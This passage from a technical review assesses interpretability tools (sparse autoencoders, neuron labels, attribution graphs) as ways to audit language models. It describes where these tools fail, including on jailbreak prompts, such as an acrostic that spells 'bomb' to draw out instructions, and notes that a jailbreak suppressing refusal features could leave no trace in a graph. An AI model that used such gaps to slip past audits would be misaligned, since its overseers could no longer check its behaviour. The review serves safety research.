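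The formula predicts the error from the whole unlabelled activation, so it shows that the SAE systematically misses certain directions but not what those directions represent. It does help to show which part of the error is likely to shrink as dictionaries grow. Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes with about the same number of active features. In the middle layers, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew, while the rest, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant across several orders of magnitude in dictionary size. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat.

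The nonlinear error affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the SAE's copy, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The nonlinear part was also harder to decompose. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. A more powerful method of choosing which features to activate improved the copies slightly but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues suggest that SAEs may need better designs as well as bigger dictionaries.

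Bushnaq describes how any dictionary of features could fall short even if it reconstructed activations without error. In a hypothetical example, a model stores a thousand animals in a space whose fifty dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, while others respond to anything furry. The activation equals the sum of the animal features and also the sum of the attribute features, so a dictionary that gave both sets their true strengths would produce twice the activation. It has to leave one set out or assign wrong strengths to both, and either way some circuits will look like a tangle of connections. One commenter objected that the attributes are the real units and an animal is merely a common combination of them. The example means that a perfect reconstruction would not prove that researchers had found the features the model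 uses.

### Reading the neurons directly

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenges the reason for building these dictionaries. It argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Because neurons are parts of the model itself, an investigator can study them without building a copy, so there is no reconstruction error. Coverage then depends on how many neurons people can describe accurately and how much of what the neurons do is missing from those descriptions, and attention heads need a separate account.

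A neuron in a current model can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata treats these two directions as "poles" that may have different jobs. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and changes in the models.

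The 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the investigator ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An investigator who counted the weak responses would list more jobs, though related ones. Cammarata also thinks that many apparently unrelated jobs result from how a neuron develops during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He regards this as a single job that has branched out, but someone matching texts against a short label might count two. He warns against treating the percentages as precise. In small sets that he examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, considering only their strong activations.

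In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe the method in more detail. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs ("experts"). For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons caused it to fire and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron to write a description of it.

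Using only these descriptions, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison was with random text, though, which is easier to reject than a passage on a closely related subject. The descriptions were also good enough to simulate strong activations token by token. When Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and substituted the simulated values, the substitution undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

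They justify concentrating on strong activations by showing that the weak ones matter little. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. This test removes activations throughout the model, whereas the SAE tests above replace the activation at one layer. Whether that rise is small again depends on what it is compared with. On the invented curve above, it would take the loss from 2.00 to about 2.06, the level of a model trained with just under half the compute.

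The 92.2% figure also leaves out the "shared expert", an MLP that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that including it raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together would require only 12% for the same loss. The group then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest, with 27 billion parameters, needed about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear label, an auditor would have to combine a great many labels to explain one token.

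According to the same reply, some of the neurons' apparent clarity may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the expert neurons' selectivity came largely from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. That may not be true of the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. A labelling study to check the 90% estimate is still to come.

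*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, supports part of Goodfire's case. It examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to represent unrelated concepts if judged only by the texts that activate it, but in both cases it adds the token "John". Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so the fact is readable even though no single neuron contains it.

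Labelling neurons is still far from predicting what a model will do. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026), argues that an explanation should be judged by how well it works in unfamiliar situations, and asks which texts Goodfire used to reach its results. It suggests testing the methods on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A simple test would be whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

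Tigges and colleagues have some evidence that their neuron descriptions work on new text. A model given a description could write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. But this tests whether a description predicts one neuron's response to text written to activate it. An auditor worried about a jailbreak would need to predict how the whole model responds to text written to defeat its safeguards.

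## Circuit tracing: what one attribution graph explains

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and neuron labels describe what a model represents, but not how one representation leads to the next, which an auditor needs to know to explain why a model refused a request. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing these steps on one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on "18L", a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

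### Replacing the MLP layers

An SAE copies an activation, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, using a few active features from a large dictionary. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The activity of feature $i$, which reads at layer $k$, is

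$$a_i = \text{JumpReLU}(e_i \cdot x^{k})$$

The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier ones write there:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{i} a_i \, d_i^{\,\ell}$$

Here $x^k$ is the residual stream at layer $k$, $e_i$ contains the weights the feature uses to read, and $d_i^{\,\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$. JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for 18L had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7%.

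The replacement model substitutes the transcoder's predictions for every MLP output. Errors in early layers change what later layers receive, so they can build up. Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model for 18L on varied text, using only tokens that 18L predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easy cases. The replacement model picked the same top token as 18L only 50% of the time.

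Agreement can be much higher on other prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, measured on the study's own prompts. An auditor would need the figure for prompts like the ones under investigation.

Copying each MLP accurately does not guarantee a good replacement model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoders copied MLP outputs about as well as sparsified versions of the model's own neurons did. But when transcoders replaced all the MLPs at once, the model's predictions differed substantially more from the original's than when sparsified neurons did. Ameisen and colleagues had found cross-layer transcoders better on every metric than neurons whose weak activations they set to zero. The ranking may therefore depend on how researchers sparsify the neurons and which kind of transcoder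 they use.

### From the replacement model to a graph

A replacement model that picks a different token from the original half the time cannot explain the original's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record how strongly each attention head attends to each token. They hold these attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps fixed in the replacement model. They then add the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction at every layer and token. These differences become the graph's error nodes.

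The local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and output on the prompt it was built for. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because the added corrections make up for its errors. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

Freezing attention also simplifies the arithmetic. All that remains between one feature and the next is multiplication by fixed numbers and addition, so the direct effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

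$$\text{edge}_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ sums the contributions of every path from the output directions of $s$ to the input weights of $t$, through the residual stream or the frozen attention heads. In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 5 and a weight of 0.6 to a "Texas" feature, so the edge between them is 5 × 0.6 = 3. If other features contribute 1.5 and error nodes contribute 0.5, the Texas feature's total input is 5, and the feature is active if that exceeds its threshold.

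The finished graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces a path back to an error node cannot trace it any further.

### Scoring and simplifying the graph

To work out which nodes matter to the output, researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges so that those entering each node sum to 1. The resulting matrix $A$ has a row for each receiving node and a column for each source. Its entries give the influence of one node on another in a single step. The entries of $A^2$ give the influence over two steps, and so on. Adding all path lengths together gives the influence matrix:

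$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Take a toy graph in which the output gets 0.7 of its input from a feature and 0.3 from an error node. The feature gets 0.8 of its own input from a prompt token and 0.2 from a second error node. The output's row of $B$ is then:

| Source | Calculation | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | one step | 0.70 |
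| Error node feeding the output | one step | 0.30 |
| Prompt token | 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Error node feeding the feature | 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.14 |

The replacement score is the share of influence that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens to the output through features. Here the tokens contribute 0.56 of a total of 1, and the other two starting points contribute 0.30 and 0.14, so the score is 0.56.

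The completeness score gives partial credit. It averages the share of each node's input that comes from tokens or features, weighting each node by its influence on the output. In the toy graph, the output node has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.7, while the feature has a weight of 0.7 and a share of 0.8. The score is (0.7 + 0.56) / 1.7, or about 0.74.

Ameisen and colleagues list a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 for the 10-million-feature transcoder, beside a representative graph for a short sentence ending in "telephone". The replacement score means that 39% of the influence on the output starts in error nodes. Ordinary transcoders, each covering one layer, had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Their graphs tend to have longer paths, and each extra step is another point where error nodes can contribute.

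Scores on small open models are higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Another open tool, *circuit-tracer*, computes the graphs and runs interventions, but only for models that already have trained transcoders. An auditor would need the developer's transcoders, or enough access to train new ones, to use it on a closed frontier model.

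Neither score tests whether the features work the way the original model does. Both scores use absolute values, so they count a push towards the output the same as a push away from it.

A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues show what pruning loses on a prompt in which 18L completes an invented acronym. Pruned nodes count as errors in these scores.

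| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then sort the remaining features by hand into groups called supernodes, because one feature rarely covers a whole concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. One feature in the smallest dictionary was active on six prompts, but in the largest dictionary almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt.

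Feature labels can also be wrong. In work on addition, researchers mistook a feature that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They could correct the mistake because they could check every pair of two-digit numbers, but no such check exists for a feature labelled "harmful request".

The simple diagrams in the published case studies show only part of the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues do not score these diagrams because they leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. An auditor who receives such a diagram should ask for the full graph and its scores.

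### From Dallas to Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It could do this by identifying the state and then recalling its capital, or by relying on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph that Lindsey and colleagues produced contains both routes:

- "Dallas" features, with some help from "state" features, activate "Texas" features.
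- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities.
- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together make "Austin" more likely, both directly and by activating "say Austin" features.
- A shortcut edge runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

The graph still describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They set a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activity, changed the model's MLP outputs to match, and let the later layers run. They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

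Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

The researchers then tried to change the intermediate step. A second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, gave them a group of "California" features. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia, taken from a prompt about Savannah, produced "Atlanta". The same method worked with British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire, which produced "Victoria", "Beijing" and "Constantinople", although some of these required a stronger intervention.

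*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses this example to argue that an attribution graph explains the substitute model first, and the original only if the substitute is faithful. The paper adds that the swap is still informative because the original model produces "Sacramento", even though the features come from the transcoder. If the transcoder had misrepresented the original's computation, its predictions would tend to fail when researchers tested them on the original.

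The swap is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the state on this prompt and can use it to choose the capital. It does not measure how much the normal answer depends on "Texas" and how much on the shortcut. An auditor could therefore certify that a two-step route is present, but not that the model always identifies the state first. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs. They chose them from the roughly one in four prompts on which the method gave them satisfying insight.

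### When the answer depends on attention

The Dallas example suits the method because its most interesting steps happen in the MLP layers. On other prompts, the main step is selecting which earlier token to attend to. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that token.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chooses option B, 1945. The graph traces its answer to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that were active on the correct option. Activating these features on option C made the model answer "C", but the researchers could only guess how attention heads used them.

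Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this step. A head decides how much to attend from one token to another by computing a score from the residual streams at the two positions. If an SAE rewrites each residual stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} f_i \, f_j \; (d_i^{\top} W d_j) + \text{terms involving offsets and errors}$$

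Here $f_i$ and $d_i$ are the activity and direction of a feature at the attending position, $f_j$ and $d_j$ are those of a feature at the position it could attend to, and $W$ is a matrix of the head's weights. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention. A second calculation shows how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads tended to attend to "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers checked this by weakening those features on option B and adding them to A or C. They could not fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

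The new method also gave an unexpected result when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads responded when the object and the colour matched, and others when they clashed. The model did not clearly work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question. Kamath and colleagues changed its answer from "Yes" to "No" by replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads' attention. The same heads appeared to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

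Kamath and colleagues used SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders to keep the number of possible paths through attention heads from growing too large. Effects through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, so an edge in their graphs may hold only very close to the original prompt. How much a head attends to one position also depends on the other positions, and researchers still have to search by hand for whatever kept the head from attending elsewhere.

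OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has since built "complete replacement models", which substitute interpretable components for attention as well as the MLPs. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, anyone can use the site to generate attribution graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, which is far smaller than frontier models.

### Error nodes and inactive features

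Error nodes matter most on unusual text, which the transcoder reproduces badly. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware that searches for passwords, written with scrambled letters and erratic capitals. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. The graph shows refusal features at the start of its reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal.

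This gap is serious for an auditor because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts, and a transcoder's average error on ordinary text is a poor guide to its error on those prompts. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training larger transcoders, fine-tuning them on the kind of text under study, and training them to preserve the model's final output as well as its activations. They also suggest tracing backwards through error nodes, which would leave the errors themselves unexplained but might show what led to them.

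By default, graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that support admitting ignorance, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model invents a fact, the explanation may be that something wrongly switched off the "can't answer" features, which would then be missing from the graph.

Researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and focusing on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This method works when researchers already suspect what is missing and can write a suitable comparison. If a jailbreak worked by suppressing a refusal feature, a graph of the jailbreak could omit that feature because it was inactive.

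### Whether the original model works the same way

Even a transcoder that made no errors on its training text might not compute its outputs the same way the original does. A table of sums and a procedure for adding give the same answer for every pair of numbers in the table, so only a pair outside the table would reveal the difference. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for using the same underlying process as the original.

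The cross-layer design makes graphs easier to read but also more likely to misrepresent the model's computation. One prompt was an analogy that paired Zagreb with Croatia and asked for the country that goes with Copenhagen. Transcoders that cover one layer each produced a long chain of "Copenhagen" features, which activated a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into "Copenhagen" features at the first layer. If the original model does contain this mutual reinforcement, the simpler graph hides it.

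Interventions can expose such differences, but they test less than they may appear to. When a graph has a direct edge from one feature to another, suppressing the first almost automatically weakens the second, because the same fixed weights determine both the edge and the measured effect. Auditors learn more from whether the change then carries through to later features and the output. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat effects on the model's output as the most important evidence.

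The tests are also coarse. Researchers usually change whole groups of features, check whether the effect goes in the expected direction, and report the layer where it is largest. They often have to push features well below zero to change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to their interventions capturing only part of the mechanism.

The study of 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how an attribution graph can be broadly right and still miss details. In the graph, one path estimates the size of the sum while another computes its last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

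To test the graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. The comparison ignores whether an effect was positive or negative.

The second check compared the effects of the same kinds of change in the local replacement model and the original, including changes unlike anything in normal use. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew markedly over the following layers. The match in direction worsened gradually, while the size of the effects could become wildly wrong,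 especially with larger dictionaries. So a larger transcoder can reconstruct activations better and still be worse at predicting what an intervention will do. An auditor should trust a graph's account of nearby steps more than a long chain that no one has tested in the original model.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) has since tested a transcoder and an SAE on a model whose true components are known. The transcoder's reconstruction was almost perfect, with a normalised error of 0.01 compared with 0.038 for the SAE, but its parts differed considerably from the true ones. The directions its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true directions, equivalent to an angle of about 45 degrees. The SAE did worse on this measure too, at 0.465.

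One proposed remedy is to train for faithfulness directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes Jacobian matching, which penalises a transcoder for responding differently from the original MLP to small changes in input. This would make the two respond alike near the training examples, but larger interventions and text unlike the training data would still need separate tests.

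## The scope and labour cost of tracing one prompt at a time

An attribution graph explains one output token on one prompt. A long answer contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, so an auditor has to trace each one or decide which ones matter, and that decision can be hard. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives little insight when a model's reasoning runs over sentences or paragraphs and no single token is the crux. They had not scaled it to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens.

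Refusals are convenient to trace because Claude 3.5 Haiku usually begins them with "I apologize", so a graph for the word "I" is a good proxy for the initial decision to refuse. A jailbreak took more work because the model changed course partway through its response. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asked the model to put the initials together and explain how to make one. The model spelled out the word, began to comply, and refused only when it started a new sentence.

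Lindsey and colleagues traced several points in this short reply, as well as the model's refusal of a direct request. In the graph for the spelled-out word, separate features promoted different letters, and nothing combined them into the concept of a bomb before the model wrote the word. In the graph for "However", which opened the refusal, features for harmful requests combined with features for the start of a sentence. Interventions suggested that the main step in the switch to refusing happened in the attention heads, which the graph does not explain, so even several graphs left part of a two-sentence answer unexplained.

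### What the published cases represent

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, though they found the share hard to quantify precisely. They describe the published examples as a biased sample, shaped by what the tools can show. Even in these cases, they say, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The one-in-four figure is based on prompts the researchers chose and on their own judgement of what counted as "satisfying". An auditor cannot infer from it how often the method would work on prompts from real use, which are often longer and messier. The figure also comes from one transcoder and one model in early 2025, so a newer set-up would need its own estimate.

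### Hours per graph

Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, a trained researcher can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though validation can take longer. These times exclude the upfront work of training a transcoder and building an interface for reading the graphs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, puts the effort at a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words.

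Birardi and Paulo (2025) say in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that an experienced tracer needs about two hours per prompt. They credit the figure to other work led by Lindsey, so it is not an independent measurement.

Computing the graph is the quick part, at least on small models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), it took seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

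These figures allow a rough estimate for an audit of 1,000 prompts, assuming one traced token per prompt, a success rate of one in four, and no validation. The main uncertainty is how long researchers spend on graphs that turn out to be unreadable, because the published times are for successful traces.

| Time spent on unreadable graphs | Total hours | Satisfying accounts | Hours per satisfying account |
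|---|---|---|---|
| As long as on the others | 1,000–2,000 | 250 | 4–8 |
| Ten minutes each | 375–625 | 250 | 1.5–2.5 |

The first row amounts to between about half a year and just over a year of full-time work for one person. The second row is probably optimistic, because it can be hard to tell a graph that needs another hour of work from one that will never make sense.

A thousand traced tokens is a small fraction of what a model writes during a long automated task. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to label the features in attribution graphs. For one dense graph, the model read 728,000 tokens and wrote 214,000. Tracing everything it wrote, at one to two hours per token, would take 214,000 to 428,000 hours, or roughly 120 to 240 years of full-time work. An audit of 1,000 tokens would cover less than 0.5% of that output.

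Tracing every token is unnecessary, since many are predictable from grammar alone. Researchers have tried two ways of covering longer text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for structural patterns that distinguish sound steps from faulty ones, but it does not identify the circuits. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute a whole span of output in a single pass, but only to tokens in the text. Their method can show which part of a document influenced an answer, but not what the model did with it.

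### From sampled prompts to unseen ones

Lindsey and colleagues limit their claims to the specific examples they studied, and their work on rhyming couplets shows why. On one prompt, features for the rhyme word "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and interventions confirmed that these features affected the line's ending. But the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. An auditor who had seen only the "rabbit" graph could not predict whether planning would appear in the next poem or, if it did not, which explanation applied.

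In a 2025 review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces". Each graph covers one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general. To find the general procedure, researchers have to study many related prompts and work out what they share. The review leaves automatic merging of graphs to future work.

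Merging might still miss the procedure if the transcoder has changed its form. Other research has found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations, but the graphs show what look like entries in a lookup table.

If an auditor traces *n* randomly chosen prompts without finding a problem, and the test never misses it, they can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 3/*n* of prompts of that kind, or 0.3% for 1,000 prompts. But if only 250 of the 1,000 graphs are readable, the limit rises to 1.2% and applies only to prompts that produce readable graphs, because the other 750 prompts could all contain the problem.

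The assumption that the test never misses a problem is also false here, because even a readable graph shows only part of the mechanism. People looking for jailbreaks also do not choose their prompts at random. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that using their method and finding no problems would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

Comparing many graphs of the same behaviour is a better way to look for general mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues did this with 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. This is evidence of a shared refusal mechanism, but it does not show that the mechanism will operate on a new jailbreak.

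Counting shared features tends to understate how far a mechanism generalises, because a transcoder often divides one concept among several narrower features (feature splitting), as with "during". Suppose a model uses the same mechanism on twelve prompts, but the transcoder represents it with one feature on six of them, a second on four and a third on two. Even the most common feature then appears on only half the prompts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the generalisation they measure as a lower bound.

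Researchers can correct for splitting by grouping similar features, but this may combine features with different functions. A feature's role can also vary between prompts. In the Dallas example, one "Texas" feature responds to the state's law and government, which matters little for naming the capital but could be important on another prompt.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) measured how much the graphs for different prompts overlap, using 100 prompts for each of several concepts. Each graph traces a probe's reading of a concept instead of an output token. The graphs shared a core of features across prompts but differed outside it. The features that best predicted the probe's reading appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The overlap was strongest for toxicity and sentiment, where a small set of features tied to particular words accounted for much of the overlap. A core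 that depends on particular words could be less reliable on text that expresses the same idea in unfamiliar words.

### Letting a language model label the graph

Sorting features into supernodes takes much of a researcher's time. Patel and colleagues tested a simple way to have GPT-5 mini do the sorting instead, using graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and makes a final pass to merge or remove groups. This costs from about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph to 60 cents for a dense one.

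The pipeline found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. A manual check of the three failures showed that the pipeline had overlooked the relevant features in two, and that the pruned graph did not contain them in the third. Switching off the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely.

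The result shows that the pipeline can find a step researchers already expect. It does not show whether the rest of each graph is labelled correctly. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to reveal the structure known from earlier work. The pipeline also ignores where features sit in the model and how they influence one another.

To test whether the method could find something unexpected, Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia snippets. A second model, GPT-5.4, scored the graphs for interest, and the researchers read the top ten, two of which were interesting. In one, the snippet described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although there was no mention of water in the snippet, and Gemma went on to name a river.

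Labelling all 1,000 graphs at 5 cents each would cost about $50, while reading them in full by hand would take at least 1,000 hours. But the researchers reviewed only the ten graphs the judge selected, so the experiment gives no estimate of how many interesting graphs the judge discarded. An auditor using such a filter to look for dangerous mechanisms would need to know its miss rate.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by which input tokens activate them and which output tokens they promote on the prompts under study. Patel and colleagues' pipeline leaves this information out. One model then writes several candidate descriptions of each group, and another uses each description to predict the group's measured effects. The system keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

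On the state-capital task in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, automatic labels predicted what activated the groups about as well as human labels did, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. The automatic labels predicted effects on the output better, with 0.81 against 0.65. The comparison favours them somewhat, because the system selected them by the same kind of score. Despite the similar averages for activation, the automatic label for the "say Austin" group clearly failed, scoring 0.44 against the human label's 0.67. Arora and colleagues also used the method to find groups of neurons that contributed to a jailbreak for harmful medical advice, and could steer the model with them.

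### Testing the labels by changing the answer

A description can match the texts that activate a group without identifying how the group affects the answer. Birardi and Paulo therefore test their groups with swaps like the one that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento". They label each feature by applying fixed rules to where it activates in a handful of short test sentences. They call these sentences "probe prompts", which are unrelated to the classifiers called probes. For example, a feature that peaks just before the word "capital" in several sentences is labelled "say capital". A researcher can trace every label back to the rule that produced it.

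The researchers compared automatic and human labels on Gemma-2-2B by trying to change the model's answer to "Austin" for the 49 states other than Texas. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states, the human groups for 38, and random features for none. Only the Dallas graph had human labels, so the automatic pipeline supplied the groups for the other states in both the automatic and human tests.

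Success fell sharply on some other kinds of question:

| Question | Swaps tried | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book containing a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

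These are best-case figures. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried up to seven combinations of groups, searched for a strength that worked, and counted a success if any attempt produced the target. They ran a similar search with the random features, so the difference between the columns is good evidence that the labels carry causal information, but much weaker evidence that a given label predicts the effect of a single intervention chosen in advance.

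### The work that remains

Newer systems also automate some of the experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an AI agent proposes hypotheses about the role of each component in a circuit and designs experiments to test them. Another model then groups components with similar functions. A researcher still has to specify the task and supply the circuit.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benmark of small transformers trained to follow known programs, so that an agent's explanations can be checked against known answers. The agent is given the circuit and has to explain its parts, so a good score would not show that it could find the relevant circuit in a frontier model. Frontier models also have no known program against which to check the agent's answer.

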